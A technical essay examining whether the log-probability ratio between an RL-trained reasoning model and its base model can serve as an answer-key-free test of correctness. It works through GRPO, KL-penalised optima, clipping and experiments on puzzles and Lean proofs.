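# Does the log-ratio between a reasoning model and its base model predict correct answers?

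## The reasoning model, its base model and the ratio between them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before answering and has had extra training to make that working more likely to lead to a correct answer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems with known solutions, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The base model is the model before this stage. Anyone with both models can compute how many times more probable the training made a given answer, and the log-ratio is the logarithm of that factor. Some theory suggests that the log-ratio should be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, which would make it a test of correctness.

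Such a test would be useful because the marking program needs an answer key. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models that score their own solutions, points out that the program can't mark answers after training, when the model meets problems that have no key. Developers usually get around this by training a second model as a judge or by having the model write a separate check of each answer. Both require extra computation, and the paper says the separate check doubles the computation per sample. The log-ratio needs only the weights of the reasoning model and its base model, which already exist.

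The log-ratio is also of interest because, if the theory holds for real models, an outsider with two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) could use it to recover part of what the training rewarded without seeing the training code. Whether the theory does hold is far from certain. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the log-ratio to score software agents. In it, Oh, Li and colleagues assume that public models lie close to the theoretical optimum, and they concede that this is barely falsifiable because developers seldom disclose their full training configurations. One way to start testing it is to use models that were rewarded for correctness, since a log-ratio that carries the reward ought to separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

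### From marks to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem *x* and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole answer *y* of *T* tokens is the product of these numbers:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks fast as an answer gets longer. A thousand-token answer in which each token has probability 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

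The program that marks the answers is called the verifier. The simplest kind extracts the final answer, compares it with the known solution and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It does not check the working, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right answer still scores 1. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) means training a model on these scores. *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite competition problems so that every answer was an integer, because a simple rule can compare integers reliably.

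The most common way to turn marks into updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model under training.) One update starts with a group of answers to the same problem, all sampled from the current model: eight in the runs of Yang and colleagues, sixteen in *DAPO*. The verifier marks each one. The algorithm then standardises the marks within the group:

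$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *R* is the mark, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's marks, and *A* is the advantage, an estimate of how much better this answer did than the model's usual attempt. Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The mean mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same number, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains for the version that rewards only the outcome. The update pushes up the probabilities of tokens in the right answers and pushes down those in the wrong answers. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem; the *DAPO* system throws such groups out and samples more.

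A clipping rule keeps each update small. Once a token's probability has moved about 20 per cent from its value at sampling, in the direction of the update, moving it further no longer improves the objective. The rule also uses a ratio of two models' probabilities. That ratio compares the current model with the version from a few updates earlier, whereas the log-ratio proposed as a test of correctness compares the model at the end of training with the model at the start.

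Training spreads credit evenly over an answer's tokens, but repeated updates can still favor the tokens that helped make answers right. If a token appears equally often in right and wrong answers, the upward and downward pushes on its probability roughly cancel. A token that tends to lead to right answers is pushed up more than down over hundreds of updates, and the log-ratio measures the accumulated shift. This is the informal case for the score, but it has a weakness, because training will also push up a phrase that merely accompanies right answers.

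GRPO as DeepSeek published it contains one more term, the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty charges the model for moving away from a frozen reference policy, normally the checkpoint from which the reinforcement learning started. In outline, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

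and the coefficient β sets the price. A large β keeps the model close to where it began.

Many recent recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* argues that the penalty comes from training on human preferences, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far. *DAPO*'s recipe took a base model with 32 billion parameters from near 0 to 50 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students. *UloRL* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also leave the penalty out, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) allows its coefficient, β, to be zero. Yang and colleagues derive their method from the penalised objective but list a KL coefficient of 0.0 in their training settings. Dropping the penalty matters because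 the derivation that links the log-ratio to the reward assumes a positive β.

### Three versions of the log-ratio

The token log-ratio compares the two models at a single position:

$$\ell_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sequence log-ratio adds these up over the answer, and the mean log-ratio divides the total by the number of tokens:

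$$L(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t, \qquad \bar{L}(y) = \frac{L(y)}{T}$$

An invented example shows all three. The problem is "What is 17 + 25?" and the answer has five tokens.

| Token | Probability, reasoning model | Probability, base model | Token log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.69 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| sum | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 42 | 0.96 | 0.64 | +0.41 |

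The sequence log-ratio is 0.88 and the mean log-ratio is 0.18. Since *e* to the power 0.88 is 2.4, the reasoning model is 2.4 times as likely as the base model to write exactly this answer. The word "So", which has nothing to do with arithmetic, makes the largest contribution to the sequence log-ratio.

A second answer consists of the single token "42", which has probability 0.30 under the reasoning model and 0.20 under the base model. Its sequence and mean log-ratios are both 0.41. The five-token answer ranks first by sum and the single-token answer ranks first by mean, though both are correct. The choice between sum and mean can therefore change the ranking, and it matters most when answers differ a lot in length.

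These quantities have several names in the literature. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the token log-ratio Δlog *p* and finds that most of its values on AIME answers are near zero. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) sums the token log-ratio over everything the model itself writes during a multi-turn task and calls the total a cumulative log-likelihood ratio. Oh and colleagues use the term "progress advantage". The sequence log-ratio times β is called the implicit reward. With β = 0.1, the five-token answer would have an implicit reward of 0.088. Multiplying every score by the same positive β does not change their order, so β does not matter for ranking answers.

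Computing the score takes little compute. One forward pass of the reasoning model over the problem and the finished answer gives the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and a second pass does the same with the reference policy. The score is the sum, over all the answer's tokens, of the reasoning model's log-probability minus the reference policy's. Neither model generates any text, and the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, shows the subtraction as one line of code in a training loop for preference data, where the result is used only for logging. Oh and colleagues re-tokenise the full record of an agent's run, truncate it from the left if it exceeds 16,384 tokens, and get the log-probabilities from one pass per run.

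The reference policy in the denominator should be the exact checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began, but developers usually don't release it. Oh and colleagues therefore used public models. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, they used the base model from before all post-training, so the ratio also reflects any other training that came in between, such as imitation of example answers. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, they could use an intermediate checkpoint. A log-ratio from a released pair thus often reflects several kinds of training, and if it fails to predict correctness, the cause might be the pair of models used rather than a flaw in the method.

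### What it would mean to predict correct answers

The question is whether, among several answers to the same problem, the right ones have higher log-ratios than the wrong ones.

Two measures are common. The first is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to score higher.

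Best-of-N instead measures how well the score selects answers. It samples N answers to each problem, keeps the one with the highest score and counts how often that answer is right. The result means little unless it is compared with random and perfect selection. For example, if four problems have four answers each, of which 4, 2, 1 and 0 are right, random selection succeeds 44 per cent of the time on average and perfect selection 75 per cent, because the last problem has no right answer. A score that picks correctly on just the first two problems gets 50 per cent, which gains only 6 of the 31 percentage points between random and perfect selection. The result also depends entirely on which answer scores highest. If correct answers to a problem score 0.8 and 0.7 and wrong ones 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the AUROC is a decent 0.67 but the selected answer is wrong.

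Many experiments pool the answers to all problems and compute a single AUROC, which can be misleading. If three of four answers to an easy problem are right and all four score 5, while one of four answers to a hard problem is right and all four score 1, the AUROC is 0.5 within each problem, no better than chance. The pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the score separates the easy problem from the hard one. Pooling can also hide a perfect ranking within each problem. If the right answer scores 10 and the wrong one 9 on one problem, and they score 2 and 1 on another, the pooled AUROC is again 0.75. A pooled figure therefore cannot distinguish these two cases. The second could apply to the log-ratio, since in theory the score includes an unknown constant that differs from problem to problem.

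Oh and colleagues compare runs both within a task and across tasks. For best-of-N, they sample eight runs of an agent on the same task and pick one. To predict success and failure, they take one run for each of 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks, so the AUROC has to be pooled across tasks, and part of it may reflect how hard the tasks are.

How the log-ratio behaves also depends on which model wrote the answers being scored. Averaged over the reasoning model's own answers, the sequence log-ratio equals the KL divergence from the reference policy, so it is never negative. Its average over the reference policy's answers is never positive. In a set that mixes answers from both models, the reasoning model's answers will therefore tend to score higher, whatever their merit. Those answers are also more often right if the training worked, so the log-ratio would appear to predict correctness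 when it mostly reflects which model wrote the answer. For answers from a third model, the average can have either sign. Oh and colleagues test that case too, using the ratio from a pair of Gemma models (Google's open models) to score runs by two Qwen models, but most of their experiments, like the one-problem illustration in Yang and colleagues, score a model's own output.

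## What theory says the ratio should measure

The argument for treating the log-ratio as a mark starts from the KL-penalised objective. If training maximises this objective exactly, each answer's mark determines its log-ratio, and anyone with both models can work backwards from the log-ratio to the mark. This result is older than language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to build a method for training on human preferences.

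### The optimum under a KL penalty

Fix one problem *x*. The goal is the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

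The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values do not sum to 1. Call their sum *Z(x)* and divide by it:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from π\*, minus log *Z(x)*. The second term does not depend on π. The first is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the identity on which everything else rests:

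$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

When right answers are marked 1 and wrong answers 0, the optimal policy is the base model's distribution with the probability of each right answer multiplied by *e* to the power 1/β, and all the probabilities then rescaled to total 1.

Suppose a problem has four possible answers and β is 0.5. The multiplier is *e*² ≈ 7.39. Right answers have a total base probability of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.8, so *Z* = 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 = 2.28.

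| Answer | Mark | Base probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 1 | 0.10 | 0.324 | +1.18 |
| Long, right | 1 | 0.10 | 0.324 | +1.18 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.220 | −0.82 |
| Long, wrong | 0 | 0.30 | 0.132 | −0.82 |

The log-ratios of right and wrong answers differ by 2.00, and multiplying this gap by β gives 1, the difference between their marks. For a given problem, the log-ratio takes only two values because the verifier gives only two marks. An answer's length and its probability under the base model have no effect. If two right answers to the same problem have different log-ratios, the model is not at this optimum.

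The *R* in the identity is the reward used in training, which may depend on more than correctness. *DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts up to 1 from answers longer than 16,384 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. A log-ratio that reflected this reward perfectly would rank that answer below a shorter correct one.

### The constant that differs between problems

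*Z(x)* is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it directly for a real model. Comparing answers to the same problem doesn't require it, because β log *Z(x)* is the same for every answer and cancels out of any difference. Yang and colleagues note that this makes ranking answers by log-ratio the obvious use of the identity, but they reject it because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens and grows in size with the length of the answer.

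Between problems the constant stays. With 0/1 marks it depends only on β and on *p*, the share of the base model's answers that are right:

$$Z(x) = 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$$

If β stays at 0.5 and the base model solves a hard problem 1 per cent of the time, log *Z* is 0.06, so right answers have a log-ratio of 1.94 and wrong ones −0.06. For an easy problem that it solves 90 per cent of the time, log *Z* is 1.91, and the log-ratios are 0.09 and −1.91. The log-ratios of the two right answers differ by 1.85, even though both answers are marked 1, because training had to raise the probability of the right answer by a large factor on the hard problem and by a factor close to 1 on the easy one.

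At the exact optimum, a ranking pooled across problems would still be perfect despite the constant. *Z* always lies between 1 and *e* to the power 1/β, so the log-ratio is never below zero for a right answer or above zero for a wrong one. But the right answer to the easy problem scores only 0.15 higher than the wrong answer to the hard one, compared with a gap of 2 within each problem. A small departure from the optimum would be enough to reverse their order.

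The two models alone don't determine the constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that adding any function of the problem to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so rewards of 0 and 1 lead to the same model as rewards of 5 and 6. One could estimate *Z* by sampling the base model and counting how often it is right, but that requires the answer key.

### Credit for single tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive a version of the identity for single tokens. Let the state *s* be the problem plus the tokens written so far. Its value *V\*(s)* is the best penalised result that any policy can expect from there. At the optimum, β times the token log-ratio is

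$$\beta\,\ell_t = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where *r* is the reward paid at that token, which is zero everywhere except at the end of the answer. This is the optimal advantage, the amount by which the token improves the prospects. Summing over the answer cancels all the values in between and leaves the mark minus the value of the starting state. That starting value is β log *Z(x)*, so the token version agrees with the one for whole answers.

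For a 0/1 verifier, the value of a state is β log(1 − *p* + *p* *e*^(1/β)), where *p* is now the base model's chance of reaching a right answer from that state. In the example with four answers, this chance starts at 0.2. Suppose the opening line sets up the right equation and raises the chance to 0.6. The tokens in that line then have a total log-ratio of 0.75. The remaining tokens add 0.42 if the rest of the solution is right, for a total of 1.18, and −1.58 if it goes wrong, for a total of −0.82. A token that leaves the base model's chances unchanged, as an opening "So" probably would, should have a log-ratio of zero.

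The formula concerns how well the base model would do from a given point, and the reasoning model might well succeed from a point where the base model would fail. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that β times the sum of the log-ratios up to any point equals an exponential average of the final score over continuations by the reference model, here the base model. This average lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum, near the mean when β is large and near the maximum when β is small. With β at 0.5, a state with a 1 per cent chance of success has a value of 0.03 and one with a 60 per cent chance has 0.79. With β at 0.04, the values are 0.82 and 0.98. A light penalty (small β) therefore makes a poor position nearly as valuable as a good one on the scale of the reward, as long as success remains possible.

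Yuan and colleagues' result holds for any two language models, because its "final score" is defined as β times the log-ratio of the whole answer. *From r to Q* similarly notes that every language model is optimal for some reward function. The result therefore holds even for models that were never trained to answer correctly, so it can't be evidence that a log-ratio tracks correctness. That would require evidence that the reward implied by a given pair of models is the verifier's reward.

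*From r to Q* trains a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries and gives qualitative evidence on single tokens. It changes a salary and a job title in a correct summary of a Reddit post, and the token log-ratios identify both errors. This training fits the ratio to preference data, so the example shows what a ratio can express but not what one contains after RLVR.

When the model is an agent that uses tools or talks to customers, its tokens alone no longer determine what comes next. Oh and colleagues prove that the token identity still holds at the optimum, where β times the log-ratio equals the advantage, which now includes an average over everything the environment might do. They prove this by solving the same penalised problem as above at each state, with the expected future value in place of the mark.

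The sum over a run, however, no longer recovers the reward. Suppose an agent sends a sensible query to a database that returns the needed record four times out of five. The query's tokens have the same log-ratio whether or not the record arrives. The lucky and unlucky runs differ in the database's reply, which the agent didn't write and the score doesn't count. Oh and colleagues consider this a benefit because the score separates the quality of an action from the state in which the agent took it. That seems right for judging decisions, but predicting whether a particular run succeeded also requires accounting for luck, which the log-ratio omits.

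They also describe the advantage as a comparison with the policy's average action, but this advantage does not average zero over the policy's own choices, as an ordinary one does. Because the value of the state includes the penalty, the average is β times the KL divergence at that position, which is positive wherever the two models differ. The advantages over a long answer by the reasoning model therefore add up to a positive total even if all its choices are typical.

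### GRPO's own penalty

The derivation so far has used the textbook objective. GRPO with its KL penalty maximises a slightly different one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, ignore clipping and derive GRPO's stationary policies, which further updates would leave unchanged.

GRPO differs from the textbook method in two ways. First, it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in the group, so the scale of the reward changes as the model improves. Second, its designers intended the penalty term to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy, but its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, which swaps the two models. The stationary policy still multiplies each reference probability by a factor that increases with the answer's expected advantage, but this factor is no longer an exponential of the reward.

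In the example, with β at 0.5 and very large groups, a hand calculation gives a stationary policy that is right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent at the textbook optimum. Right answers have a log-ratio of 1.47 and wrong ones −1.82. The gap times β is 1.65, so the identity no longer gives the mark. Right answers still have higher log-ratios than wrong ones, which is enough to rank them, and the prediction that all right answers to a problem share one value still holds. Vojnovic and Yun add that switching to the direct KL divergence and no longer dividing by the standard deviation would restore the textbook form.

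### Without a penalty

The argument above doesn't apply to recipes that drop the KL penalty, because their objective is just the expected mark. Any policy that gives only right answers achieves the maximum of 1, whether it spreads its probability evenly over them or puts it all on one. Maximizing the expected mark therefore requires giving wrong answers zero probability, but it doesn't determine the log-ratios of the right ones.

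Suppose training without a penalty takes the four-answer problem to the following probabilities.

| Answer | Base probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 0.10 | 0.98 | +2.28 |
| Long, right | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| Short, wrong | 0.50 | 0.009 | −4.02 |
| Long, wrong | 0.30 | 0.001 | −5.70 |

This policy is right 99 per cent of the time, but the long right answer is ten times less likely than it was under the base model. Its log-ratio is therefore negative, and a threshold of zero no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The log-ratios of the two right answers differ by 4.58, while the long right answer's log-ratio is only 1.71 higher than the short wrong answer's.

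The ranking still holds in the table, but nothing guarantees it. If 0.009 of probability moved from the long right answer to the short right one, their probabilities would be 0.001 and 0.989. The model would still be right exactly 99 per cent of the time, so the verifier would reward it as before. But the long right answer would have a log-ratio of −4.61, below the short wrong answer's −4.02.

How much this matters in practice depends on which answers one scores. That long right answer would rarely appear in a sample from the trained model, which would write it once in a thousand attempts, but the base model would write it once in ten.

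### Does clipping replace the penalty?

Oh and colleagues reply that recipes without a KL penalty still clip their updates, which their Proposition 2 claims amounts to a hidden KL constraint. If the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for every token in every state, the KL divergence at each position is at most about ε²/2, or 0.02 when ε is 0.2. This bound comes from the second-order term when the divergence is expanded around a ratio of 1. The first-order terms average to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

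The algebra is correct but the premise is wrong, because GRPO and *DAPO* clip against a recent snapshot of the model, not against the reference policy. *DAPO*'s algorithm replaces that snapshot at every step, so a token's probability can rise by 20 per cent in one round and by another 20 per cent in the next. After 25 such rounds it has grown by a factor of 1.2²⁵, or about 95. *DAPO* sets its upper limit at 28 per cent, which would allow a factor of about 480 over the same number of rounds, although only a token that started out rare could grow that much, since probabilities cannot exceed 1. A token can also pass the limit within a single round, because clipping only stops the objective from rewarding further movement of that token, and updates aimed at other tokens change the same weights.

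*DAPO*'s reason for dropping the penalty also counts against the premise. The proposition requires the log-ratio to be near zero at every token, but that may be true only of most tokens, as *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found.

Even if the premise were true, a policy could also stay close to the reference policy without having the form that the identity requires. If each of the four answers is a single action and every ratio must stay between 0.8 and 1.2, the best available policy raises both right answers to 0.12, for an accuracy of 24 per cent. The wrong answers must then share the remaining 0.76, and the reward doesn't depend on how they split it. One solution gives the short wrong answer 0.40 and the long wrong answer 0.36, so the long wrong answer has a ratio of 1.2, the same as the right answers. This policy satisfies the proposition's bound and earns the highest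 reward possible under it, but its log-ratio doesn't distinguish the long wrong answer from the right ones.

A better defence of the log-ratio relies on the snapshots. If each round maximised the expected advantage minus a KL penalty towards the latest snapshot, the derivation at the start of this section would apply to every round, with that snapshot as the reference. Each round would multiply an answer's probability by an exponential of its advantage, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. After many rounds, the log-ratio to the original checkpoint would be the answer's accumulated advantage, up to a multiplier and a constant. All right answers to a problem have the same expected advantage in a given round, so they would all end up with the same log-ratio, above that of every wrong answer, even without a penalty for leaving the base model.

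Clipping only roughly resembles such a penalty. In *DAPO*'s example, which uses a 20 per cent limit, training gains nothing by raising a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the cap is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, whereas the idealised update would multiply the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor. Only experiments can show how far real training departs from this ideal.

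### Training that stops short of the optimum

Real training runs also stop long before any optimum. Vojnovic and Yun mention 0.04 as the default β in a widely used Hugging Face training library. At the textbook optimum with that value, a model whose base was right 20 per cent of the time would give a wrong answer about once in 18 billion attempts. No reasoning model is nearly that accurate on problems of this difficulty. *DAPO* discards groups of answers that all get the same mark and can still fill its batches, so its model also falls short of the maximum on its own training set.

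Stopping training early can still leave the ranking intact. If each update makes right answers more probable and wrong ones less probable, the log-ratio is just smaller than theory predicts. But an update acts directly only on the answers the model sampled. The probability of any other answer, including every answer to a problem outside the training set, changes only because it depends on the same weights. The objective is an average over training problems, so the identity doesn't cover new problems, which are the ones where a test without an answer key would be useful.

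For the direction of the updates there is a theorem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, distinguish between a right final answer and sound reasoning, meaning working that is logically accurate and complete. They assume that sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability *a*, that unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability *b*, and that groups are large and contain both right and wrong answers. If a share *q* of the model's attempts is sound and σ is the standard deviation of the marks, the expected advantages are

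$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-q)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-q(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 30 per cent of attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the correct answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent. Sound attempts then get an average advantage of +1.00 and unsound ones −0.43, so on average GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely even though the verifier does not check it. The proof does not assume a KL penalty or convergence, which makes it the most relevant theory for models as people train them in practice.

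The theorem supports the log-ratio less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, it covers only averages over all sound and all unsound attempts, under a simplified update that has no clipping and leaves out how shared weights spread the change. An unsound attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets the same positive advantage as a flawless proof. Second, and more seriously, the proof uses no property of reasoning except that *a* is greater than *b*, so it equally shows that GRPO rewards every habit that goes along with right answers. If boxed final answers are right more often than unboxed ones, perhaps because the model boxes an answer when it has finished the problem, the same algebra gives boxing a positive expected advantage. The log-ratio adds together the effects of all these habits.

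### A test of authorship

If either the reasoning model or the reference policy wrote a text, the sequence log-ratio gives the best test of which one did, whatever the training rewarded. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), which considers a test that compares the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the text with a cut-off. No other test with the same rate of false alarms identifies more of the reasoning model's texts. The sequence log-ratio is the logarithm of this ratio, so comparing it with the logarithm of the cut-off gives the same result.

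At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the reasoning model's answers to a problem differ from the base model's only in that more of them are correct, so correctness is the best evidence of which model wrote an answer. Away from that optimum, anything that training changed is evidence, including frequently used phrases, layout and typical length.

*From r to Q* shows that a good answer can have a negative log-ratio, even when the log-ratio correctly ranks preferred answers above rejected ones. The reference policy's own answers have a negative average log-ratio as soon as training changes the model. When developers first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers in their data and then use it as the reference, the reference would write answers roughly like the preferred ones. The log-ratio of the preferred answers should then fall during preference training, and it did in the summarisation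 experiment. The log-ratio of the rejected answers fell further, so the preferred answers still ranked higher.

The policy trained without a penalty is another example of this. Suppose that, before we see an answer, the trained model and the base model are equally likely to have written it. If it is the long right answer, the chance that the trained model wrote it is 0.01 out of 0.11, or 9 per cent. For the short wrong answer, the chance is 2 per cent. Both figures are correct probabilities of authorship, even though the long answer deserves full marks.

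## Experiments where the training reward is known

Researchers who run the training themselves know the reward and the starting checkpoint, so they can test whether the log-ratio identifies the answers that earned the reward. They can also use a reward unrelated to correctness and see what the training changes.

### Two puzzle games

Oh and colleagues tested this directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on two puzzle games for 200 steps. Their method was built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and every move happens as intended. In FrozenLake, the player crosses slippery ice to reach a goal, and the intended move happens only 80 per cent of the time.

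The test for each game used 64 puzzles held out from training. Out of 128 sampled attempts at each puzzle, the one with the highest score was selected. The score averaged the token log-ratios within each step, then averaged over the steps. With the true starting checkpoint as the reference policy, the selected attempts solved all 64 Sokoban puzzles, though this result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent on new puzzles.

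They then replaced the reference with a stand-in, Qwen2.5-3B, the base model from before instruction tuning. The selected attempt now succeeded only 4.1 percentage points more often than a random one. The log-ratio to the stand-in splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{instruct}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{instruct}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

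The first part is the effect of the 200 steps of Sokoban training. The second is the effect of Alibaba's instruction tuning, which came earlier and so can't reflect the Sokoban reward. The second part still varies between attempts, for instance with how closely the wording resembles a chat assistant's, and here it seems to have obscured most of the first part.

Using the average of the base and final models' weights as the reference closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the base model and the true reference. The averaged model presumably contains some of the instruction tuning, so less of it remains in the ratio. This plain averaging needs only the two checkpoints an outsider would have, but it mostly made the score worse on an airline customer-service benchmark.

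In FrozenLake, all three references beat random choice by similar amounts but fell far short of perfect selection. The game's randomness explains the shortfall, since the log-ratio doesn't measure luck. If a careful route succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a reckless one 20 per cent, a score that always identified careful play would select a successful attempt 60 per cent of the time. Perfect selection is based on the outcomes, and at least one of 128 attempts nearly always succeeds. A more accurate reference can't identify the lucky attempts, which may be why the true checkpoint had no clear advantage in this game.

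The Sokoban result is the best evidence so far that a by-product log-ratio can identify success, but it concerns only the top-ranked attempt out of 128. The other 127 could be in almost any order without changing the result. Successful attempts may also differ from failures in superficial ways, such as ending sooner, and the ratio could reflect those differences. A few moves in a fixed format are also very different from a mathematical solution of several thousand tokens. Oh and colleagues themselves call for more controlled experiments on how closely real training approximates the theory.

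### Correct proofs that the base model rarely writes

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, all correct answers to a problem have the same log-ratio, however rare they were before training. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) examines whether GRPO helps a model find proofs it would otherwise miss, but its data also bear on this prediction.

Their model writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number doesn't count as correct. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and trained it with GRPO for one pass over 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts per theorem and a KL coefficient of 0.02. For the first 800 training problems, they computed the probability of each sampled proof under the initial and final models. The sequence log-ratio compares these two probabilities,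 and the reference here is the actual checkpoint that training started from.

The raw ratios had such extreme outliers that He and colleagues used a cruder measure. They ranked the 32 attempts at each theorem by their probability under the initial model. For each rank, they then counted how often training had raised the probability of a correct proof, that is, how often its log-ratio was positive. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the least likely ones. He and colleagues call this rank bias.

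Rare correct proofs became less probable in this experiment, although in theory only wrong proofs should. Some fall in probability is expected, because the samples probably come from early in training, when the model was still close to the reference policy, and the log-ratio averages below zero over the reference policy's own answers.

In practice too, a log-ratio below zero may only mean that a correct proof is unusual. Whether the ranking also fails depends on how far the probability of wrong proofs fell, which can't be determined from this measure because it covers only correct proofs and records the direction of the change but not its size. If wrong proofs fell further than correct ones, the log-ratio would still rank them correctly. Otherwise, it would mainly misrank unusual correct proofs. Best-of-N would suffer less when the sample also contained a common correct proof, which would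 tend to score highest.

GRPO's objective does not favour likely proofs. Doubling a tiny probability raises the objective as much as doubling a large one, and takes less probability away from other answers, so He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes the bias towards likely proofs. They found two remedies. The first is to take two or three gradient steps on each batch instead of one. The first step pushes the likely proofs past the clipping limit, so later steps act on the rare ones. The second is an "unlikeliness reward", which cuts the reward for a correct proof by about 25 per cent if it was the most probable of the 32 and by almost nothing if it was the least probable.

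Using both remedies, with the KL coefficient raised to 0.10, reversed the pattern, so that training was more likely to raise the probability of rare correct proofs than common ones. This run solved 8,065 of the 9,600 training problems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model. The unlikeliness reward changes what training rewards, so theory would predict part of the reversal. Extra gradient steps also reduced the bias, even though they don't change the reward. The log-ratio of a correct answer therefore depends on the number of gradient steps, which most developers would consider a minor detail and which an outsider can't determine from the two checkpoints.

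### Random, format-only and wrong-label rewards

If the log-ratio predicts correctness because it reflects the verifier's reward, it should stop predicting correctness when a model is trained on a reward that gives no information about which answers are correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on such rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. They didn't score answers by log-ratio, but their results show how much a model can improve without a meaningful verifier.

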